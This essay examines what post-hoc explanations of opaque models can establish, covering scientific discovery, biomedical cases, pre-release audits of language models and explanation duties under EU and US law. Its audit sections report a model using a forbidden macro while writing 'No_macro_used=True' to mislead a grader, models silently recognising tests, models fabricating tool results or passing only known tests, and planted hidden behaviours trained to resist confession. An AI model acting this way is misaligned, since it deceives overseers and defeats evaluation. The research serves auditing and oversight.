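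People can test AlphaZero's ideas without trusting AlphaZero, because the rules of chess are completely known. A grandmaster who doubts a queen sacrifice AlphaZero played can play out the position. Someone who learns an idea from a medical model can't test it this way, because no one fully knows the rules that determine how a patient will respond.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

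Scientists often train an accurate model, explain it, and treat the explanation as a discovery about nature. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this does not follow, however accurate the model and however faithful the explanation. They describe a chain:

f ← h ← g

Here f is the natural process, h is the model that approximates it, and g is the explanation that approximates the model. Scientists test accuracy by comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither test shows whether the model works the same way as the natural process.

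Suppose an infection always raises the levels of two substances in the blood, X and Y, together. One causes fever, and the other is a harmless by-product. A model predicts fever from X alone, and a faithful explanation shows this.

| Situation | Model's prediction | Outcome if X causes fever | Outcome if Y causes fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| No infection, X and Y low | No fever | No fever | No fever |
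| Infection, X and Y high | Fever | Fever | Fever |
| Infection, with a drug that removes only X | No fever | No fever | Fever |

Hospital records contain only the first two situations. The model is right about every patient on record, whichever substance causes the fever. Records from more hospitals don't help, because they only add patients in the same two situations. To find out which substance is responsible, someone has to give patients the drug. The idea for this test comes from thinking about fever, not from the model's accuracy or the explanation's faithfulness.

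Oh and Jin give a real example of a spurious pattern that did not hold in new data. Networks trained to detect a viral lung infection in chest X-rays relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Infected and healthy patients' X-rays came from different sources, so the markers helped to predict the diagnosis. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanations had been faithful throughout, but they presented the markers the same way as cloudy patches in the lung. Only people who knew where the images came from could tell that the patches were signs of the disease and the markers were not.

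The argument applies even to a model that is right in every possible case. If a builder stacks bricks in rows of 1, 2, 3 and so on, the first four rows contain 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 bricks. A model could calculate the total for n rows as n(n + 1)/2, which gives 4 × 5 / 2 = 10 for four rows and is right for any number of rows. A faithful explanation of the model would describe a multiplication and a halving, but the builder only added one row after another.

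A scientist's model might happen to work as nature does, and then the explanation would also be true of nature. But the scientist would have got equally good accuracy figures and faithfulness test results with a model that worked differently, so Oh and Jin conclude that those results can't justify believing that the explanation is true of nature.

One possible reply is that designers can build the model to represent only plausible causes. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of such a model may describe nature correctly. But the designers supplied the knowledge of which causes are plausible, so they did not discover it by explaining the model.

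### Hypotheses and predictions

Oh and Jin's argument still allows a weaker use, in which scientists treat an explanation as a hypothesis about how nature might work and then investigate it. Even this requires outside knowledge, because some of the patterns a model relies on will be coincidences in its data. If laboratory work had already shown that X raises body temperature in mice, the explanation of the fever model would be a good reason to study X in people. Scientists nearly always have some knowledge of this kind, so the argument is less damaging in practice than it sounds, and mainly rules out publishing the explanation as the finding.

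Accurate prediction is enough for some purposes. Oh and Jin discuss the philosopher Juan Durán's reliabilist view that a model's good record of tracking the truth can justify believing its outputs. They agree with this for prediction. A ward that needs to know which patients will have a fever tonight can use the model whether X or Y causes the fever. But a doctor who wants to treat the fever by removing X needs to know whether X is the cause.

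A scientific discovery may not need an explanation either. *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility* discusses halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with a deep-learning model while knowing little about why the model had selected it. Experiments showed that halicin worked against several kinds of bacteria and in infected mice, so researchers could judge this one drug without an explanation. An explanation is more useful for deciding what to look for in the next drug.

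### A blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published a case in which explaining a model led to a hypothesis that researchers could test on new patients. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* concerns Pleiades, a model that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA. Blood contains loose fragments of DNA from dying cells, and Prima Mente had used Pleiades to distinguish people with Alzheimer's from healthy people by these fragments. The data came from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

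The researchers expected the model, Pleiades, to rely on methylation, a chemical tagging of DNA that earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features, and gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. Cancer researchers already study fragment length, but according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically explored it for Alzheimer's.

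To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers built a simple statistical model from fragment lengths alone. They calculated seven measures of length for each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training data. They built comparison models from methylation and from estimates of which cells the fragments came from, and tested all the models on 25 people from a separate study. The scores give the probability that a model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so guessing would score 0.5.

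| Information used | Score on the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing in people whose data had not been used to suggest it. But the test included only 25 people, so the intervals are very wide, and those for length and methylation overlap so much that the ranking could change in a larger study. The same researchers also both made the discovery and tested it. The combined model scored 0.51 on data from people with Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to detect brain disease in general.

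The test shows that fragment length may help predict the diagnosis, but not why. Goodfire acknowledges that length could reflect the disease or an artifact of how the data were collected, and that it would take laboratory work to find out which. Researchers could have thought of fragment length without looking inside a model, since it is one of the simplest properties of a piece of DNA, but the explanation helped them choose it from a very large number of possibilities. Prima Mente is now running longitudinal studies, according to GEN, a biotechnology news site.

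### Whales, scans and heartbeats

A similar approach helped researchers find a new pattern in sperm whale codas, the short series of clicks that the whales exchange. Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new* describes a network that learned to invent codas that could pass as real. Researchers studied how it did this and found that frequency mattered, so the linguist Gašper Beguš went back to recordings of real whales and removed the gaps between clicks to make the frequencies easier to study. *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues, 2025) reports patterns that resemble human vowels.

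Later work found that one of the two vowel-like types lasts significantly longer than the other, according to National Geographic's *We’re one step closer to understanding the sperm whale ‘alphabet’*. Anyone can look for these patterns in the recordings without using the network. No explanation of the network could show whether the patterns mean anything to a whale.

Researchers can also test hypotheses from a model in bulk. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to extract 4,285 features from models of abdominal scans, radiology reports and blood tests. The team checked each feature against 141 diseases that patients might develop one to four years later. Of the 604,185 feature-disease pairs, 4,463 passed a strict statistical threshold, and the team then tested those pairs on 26,976 other patients.

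| Patients | Associations that held up |
|---|---|
| Same site, different patients | 69.3% |
| Second site | 74.3% |
| Third site, in another state (scans and reports only) | 54.7% |

Many of the results were already familiar to doctors. For example, a feature that responds to reports of cirrhosis predicted liver cancer at every site. Others may be new, since radiologists had not consistently mentioned nearly half of the high-risk scan features in their reports. Holland and colleagues also compared their ten best concepts for each disease with the ten best markers from published research. In new patients, 64.8% of the associations from the models held up, against 41.2% of those from the literature.

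These tests don't depend on whether the explanation was faithful, because a feature can predict disease in new patients even if it has the wrong name or the model barely uses it. An unfaithful method would probably waste more of the researchers' time on bad ideas, but testing would expose many of these. Testing at these hospitals can't rule out a confounder present at all of them, just as more records could not separate X from Y. The associations therefore need further study before they can be treated as causes.

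In June 2026, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Nature* on predicting sudden cardiac death. They trained a network on more than 440,000 Swedish heart recordings, and it flagged about 2.2% of patients as high-risk, according to Scientific American. To see what the network had found, they generated realistic heartbeats and altered them step by step to raise the predicted risk, as the podcast Code & Cure explains. This revealed a slurring near the end of the heartbeat's main spike that nobody had described before, according to Patient Care Online (2026).

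Omnicuris reports that the network's predictions were also accurate in patients from the United States and Taiwan, which is good evidence for the risk score. The team hypothesises that the slurring reflects electrical signals spreading through the heart in a disorganised way, which could set off a fatal rhythm. Accurate predictions don't test this hypothesis. To test it, researchers would need to measure how the signals travel in the hearts of people with and without the slurring.

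## Using explanations to oversee a model

Researchers can study the slurred heartbeat for years before any doctor relies on it, but a hospital or bank that already uses a model needs people to oversee it now. Overseeing a model means detecting its faults, correcting them and taking responsibility for them. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may be useless for another.

| Job | What the overseer needs to know | Example |
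|---|---|---|
| Overrule one output | Whether this output is wrong | A doctor ignores a false alarm |
| Find a fault nobody suspected | How the model behaves on cases nobody has examined | An engineer discovers that an X-ray model relies on a hospital's tag |
| Correct the fault | What causes it, and whether the repair worked | The engineer removes the tags, retrains the model and tests it again |
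| Answer to the person affected | What decided this person's case | A bank tells an applicant why it refused a loan |

### Overruling one output

The experiments on overreliance, which concern the first job, found that explanations add little accuracy on average. In two experiments with 223 physicians, *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors notice a faulty model once they see what happens to their patients.

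Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because both groups recovered at the same rates. In the first experiment the drug worked moderately well, and in the second it did nothing. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

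| Experiment and label | Recovery with drug | Recovery without drug | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, highly sensitive | 70% | 20% | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1, less sensitive | 70% | 20% | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2, highly sensitive | 70% | 70% | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2, less sensitive | 70% | 70% | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when they prescribed and still believed them after 60 outcomes. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 34 patients and left 26 untreated, which was enough of each to see that the drug made no difference. Physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average.

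The labels explain the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients, but probably not all of the overestimate. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the study had no group without labels. Vinas and colleagues also accept that deferring to the system may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, may have assumed someone had validated the system, and are used to following protocols. On a real ward they would know more about each patient, though they would rarely learn the outcome so quickly.

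None of the physicians saw an explanation, so the study doesn't show whether one would have helped. But it shows that a person may not overrule a model even with the authority and evidence to do so. An explanation of the labels might have revealed an absurd basis for them, but a running count of recoveries with and without the drug would have been a more direct warning.

### One case and the cases to come

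A doctor who correctly overrules a model's output protects one patient but doesn't change the model. Protecting later patients requires understanding how the model behaves in general, and explanations of single predictions are a poor guide to that. Günther and colleagues proved that many different functions can share the same explanation at one point. Sampling is also a problem, because these explanations cover only the predictions someone chooses to examine.

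Suppose an X-ray model relies on a tag that appears in 1% of images, and a heatmap reveals this whenever the tag is present. An engineer who reviews 50 random images has a 61% chance of seeing no tag (0.99⁵⁰). The engineer would need to review about 300 images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the tag appears only at a hospital that has not yet bought the model, the engineer will not find it in images from other hospitals. Reviewing the model's mistakes may not help either, because relying on a shortcut like this tag often makes the model right on the data its developers have.

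Sampling gets harder when a model acts over many steps. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, argue that explanation methods designed for single predictions work poorly for such systems, because a small early error can spread to the later steps that depend on it. An explanation of only the last step, even an accurate one, could therefore make a bad decision look reasonable.

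### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

The sampling example assumes that the engineer would recognise the problem on seeing it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested that assumption by building models with known shortcuts. They used X-rays of hands, from which a model estimates the maturity of a child's bones, as well as X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In the training images for one class, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then measured how strongly the trained model relied on the mark:

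spurious score = (images that switch to the marked class when someone adds the mark) / (unmarked images that the model had put in other classes)

Models scoring above 0.85 counted as faulty, and those scoring below 0.1 counted as sound. For the hand X-rays with the tag, the table compares heatmaps by visual similarity. Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. An "ideal" heatmap highlights only the tag.

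| Method | Faulty model, tagged image: similarity to the ideal heatmap | Sound model, tagged image: similarity to the ideal heatmap | Untagged image: similarity between the two models' heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The first column is encouraging because someone who suspects the tag can look at a tagged image and see it highlighted. But the second column shows that heatmaps also highlight the tag for a model that doesn't use it, so an engineer could spend weeks fixing a fault that doesn't exist. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

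TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and gave fewer false alarms. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, its scores for faulty and sound models were too similar to tell apart. A third kind of explanation, which ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, also worked only if the user already knew which image to ask about.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Only some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

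| What people saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, people with heatmaps or TCAV scores still rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, which is a little better than the researchers' summary suggests. They seem to have noticed something, but their rating of 3 was neutral, and a company that wanted to release the model could easily ignore it.

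Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. In their test on simple drawings, even random heatmaps scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal. They therefore measured how much information about a shortcut the explanations contain, whether or not a person could see it. They trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models. They then used explanations from 70 of each to train a program to tell the two kinds apart, and tested it on the other 60 models.

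| Explanation | Accuracy for a small square | For a stripe | For noise across the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| Influential training images | 89% | 88% | 80% |
| Concepts | 72% | 71% | 74% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the explanations do contain clues that people may be missing. Cardozo and colleagues present this as evidence that explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts, but their program had learned from 70 models with the exact shortcut it was meant to detect. An engineer who has one suspicious model and doesn't know what might be wrong with it has no such examples. The result better supports building automatic detectors of common shortcuts, such as tags and scanner types, than asking people to study more heatmaps.

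### Reading a language model before release

Auditors of a language model have no fixed list of likely shortcuts to check, so they need tools that suggest what to look for. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it used natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in text. The descriptions helped the auditors trace the model's switches into foreign languages to training examples in which the prompt had been translated but the reply had not.

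Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model later used, and almost never any other foreign language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was not English. One prompt mentioned vodka, which might have explained the Russian, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. Having found no good clue in the prompt, the researchers turned to the training data.

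The auditors already knew about the fault, because a reply in Russian is easy to notice. The descriptions helped them guess its cause, and the training data confirmed the guess.

Another audit examined a case in which Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros (stored commands). The model used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. A careful reader could have spotted the contradiction, but the descriptions also suggested that the model meant to mislead whoever graded the work, which nobody could have read in the output. That claim is harder to confirm than the one about Russian, because no file records what the model intended.

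The same tool may show when a model recognises a test, which matters to auditors because good behaviour is then weaker evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were counted. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own text.

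The researchers could not check the model's beliefs directly, so they tested whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they pushed the activations towards "this is a test" and fell when they pushed them away from it. More realistic prompts either lowered it or left it unchanged. But the measure missed some cases. In one evaluation, the model's replies stated suspicion of a test more often than the descriptions indicated it, apparently because the 50 sampled points usually fell elsewhere in a long reply. Describing every point becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, and many audits involve longer transcripts.

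### Planted faults

Case studies can't show how often a tool succeeds, because auditors don't know how many faults they missed. Researchers therefore train models to have a particular fault and see whether an auditor who doesn't know about it can find it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that was trained on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases in the programs that grade AI replies, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then investigated the model. When given descriptions of the model's activations, the agent could find the underlying cause of the model's behavior even without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agent.

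The descriptions had little effect on how many individual biases the agent found. They mainly helped it connect a bias it had noticed to a general habit of pleasing the grader. They were unnecessary when the agent could search the original documents, where a query for "reward model" found the answer almost immediately. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not their underlying cause, so an auditor who chose that layer could have missed the cause.

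*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on a much larger set of models, 56 in all. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half had learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess, by either a weaker or a stronger method. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each one and submitted ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

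With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target's internals. It had another language model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. The table shows the average effect of five tools that read or alter activations, in percentage points compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Weaker training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
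|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Example conversations | About 0 | −3.8 |

These averages somewhat understate how well explanations performed, because one of the five tools instead alters the model's activations to try to make it more honest, and it made results worse. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, were among the best of the five. On one model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But two of the methods that only generated prompts found it in 15, so reading the activations was not essential even for this model.

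Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce the right clue without improving the audit. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. In other runs, agents ignored their tools or followed false leads from them. Stronger agents or people might do better, but a hospital or AI company that buys an explanation tool still needs someone who can form hypotheses from its clues and test them.

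### Tests that resemble an audit

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing tested activation descriptions on smaller tasks taken from auditing. Their target was Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

Researchers tested whether descriptions of Qwen's activations reveal knowledge that the model fails to report. They asked Qwen to estimate a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For nearly all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. The descriptions therefore contained information that ordinary questioning had not brought out. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the descriptions benefit an auditor only when no model that reads the text better is available.

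In another test, a judge had to work out from a description of Qwen's activations whether a misleading mark had caused an error. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct answer, followed by one with the square next to a wrong answer. When Qwen chose a wrong answer, the researchers removed the square to see whether the choice changed. Bazzani and Mossing's several improvements to the autoencoder improved the results of most of their tests, but not this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues had already found that activation tools did not help predict the effects of prompt edits.

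A third test used cases where Qwen, given a clerical task and a broken tool, silently made up a result. Descriptions sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented its answer as fake. Averaging the activations over a longer stretch of text made these signs easier to find, as long as the stretch stayed within the invented part. This could reduce the work of auditing long transcripts. But averaging also hid a secret word that appeared mainly at one point in the activations, so an auditor has to know roughly how widely the evidence is spread.

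Longer training did not always produce better descriptions. All the test scores rose sharply during the first 100 rounds. After that, the activations could be reconstructed more accurately from the descriptions, but the descriptions became less informative about books' periods and the methods behind mathematical answers. A developer who tracked only the reconstruction score would have kept training and ended up with a worse auditing tool.

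### From planted faults to natural ones

Researchers can measure success on planted faults because they know what the faults are, but planted faults may also be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations, while a natural fault may have effects throughout the network. A planted fault can also be described in a short sentence, because somebody had to write one to create it. The auditor also knows that there is a fault to find.

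In *AuditBench*, the success rate depended heavily on how the same 14 behaviours were planted. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviours from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned them from conversations and had the stronger training. The rate for natural faults may therefore not be similar to either.

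Karvonen and colleagues studied natural behaviours, so their null result supports the pessimistic view, though they asked whether a particular edit would change an answer rather than whether the model had a hidden tendency. The language-switching case supports the optimistic view, since nobody planted that fault. But Anthropic's researchers chose which cases to publish, and they have not reported how many plausible descriptions led to no finding. An AI company could provide this information by recording every hypothesis its auditors take from an explanation and later publishing the share that other evidence confirmed.

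An audit that found no faults would not justify calling a model safe, even if the auditors had a good success rate on planted faults. The result means little unless they know how often their tools would have detected the kind of fault in question.

### Correcting the fault

Once an engineer suspects that a model relies on a tag, they can use the spurious score to check, without any heatmap. They can then remove the tags from the training images, retrain the model and calculate the score again. A fall from 0.9 to 0.05 would be good evidence that the repair worked. A heatmap that no longer highlights the tag would be weaker evidence, because heatmaps often highlighted it even for sound models.

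Explanations are most useful for correcting a model when they identify a cause that someone can change. The mismatched translations gave Anthropic's engineers specific training examples to repair. A description that only restated the symptom, such as "the model is about to write in Russian", would not have given them examples to repair.

Correcting the explanation instead of the model is risky. Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon describes a small training run in which an accidental penalty on the written reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less often, with no sign that it took fewer. An overseer who trains a model until its explanations look harmless may hide a fault without fixing it. A hospital that bought its model from a vendor usually can't retrain it, so it can only report the problem, restrict the model to patients on whom it works, or stop using it.

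### What the law requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret and properly use the outputs. The instructions must cover matters such as accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps to explain an output. Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its outputs and stop it.

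Neither article is in force yet for these systems. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates for the part of the Act that contains both articles:

| Type of high-risk system | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, including credit scoring, recruitment and the administration of justice | 2 December 2027 |
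| Systems in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

According to Legal 500, a system on the market before its compliance date falls under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Many of the opaque models that banks and hospitals use today could therefore remain exempt for years.

Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system for one of the listed uses, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused borrower could use this right, but a patient whose doctor used an AI medical device usually could not.

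It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* states that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change, and Article 86 is not in the sections that Legal 500 lists as postponed. If so, the right to an explanation already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until December 2027.

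European data-protection law already gives people a similar right. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on it in February 2025, in Case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer a poor risk. The Court held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their personal data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. It suggested that telling a person how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

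In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender cannot just say that an applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary says that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

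### Whether the methods can meet these duties

Counterfactual search fits the Court's suggestion closely, because it can show an applicant how different data, such as $1,000 less debt, would have changed the result. But the bank can choose which counterfactual to give. If the model would also have approved the loan had the applicant lived in another district, the bank could truthfully mention the debt and say nothing about the address. A refused applicant could not detect this, but an authority with access to the model could do so by running the application with different addresses.

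American rules ask for something closer to feature attribution, and they leave open the same choice of reference that changes SHAP values. For scoring systems, the commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. Suppose that a lender's pass mark is 60 points:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
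|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 25 | 32 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 22 | 24 |
| Years in current job | 10 | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 45 | 61 | 71 |

The applicant lost the most points on debt (7) when compared with people who barely passed, but on payment record (12) when compared with all applicants. Both reasons are true, and the lender may give either as the main one.

This scorecard adds up points, so a lender can read the losses directly from the table, and they equal the SHAP values for each reference group. An opaque model with interactions has no separate points for each factor, so a lender using one has to choose an attribution method. The interventional version of SHAP seems safer, because the conditional version can credit an input that the model never uses, and the lender could then give the applicant a reason that played no part in the decision.

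Article 86 requires more than an explanation of the model. If a loan officer makes the final decision, the applicant is entitled to know what role the score played in it. Examining the model alone can't show this, because the loan officer may have followed the score without thinking or ignored it completely. The bank needs a record of how its staff use the score. Günther and colleagues' doubts about Article 86 concern the duty to explain the model. They question whether local explanations of complex models are informative enough to count as meaningful.

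To meet Articles 13 and 14, a bank or hospital probably needs accuracy figures for different groups of people and a list of known failures more than heatmaps. Auditors can use explanations to find faults for that list before release. But Article 14 also depends on the person overseeing the model noticing when it is wrong. The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* could override the system at every decision and saw each result, yet most of them continued to follow it. A hospital could formally comply with Article 14 by giving its doctors the same powers. To find out whether those doctors actually provide oversight, it would have to insert known errors into their work, with safeguards for patients, and count how many they catch.
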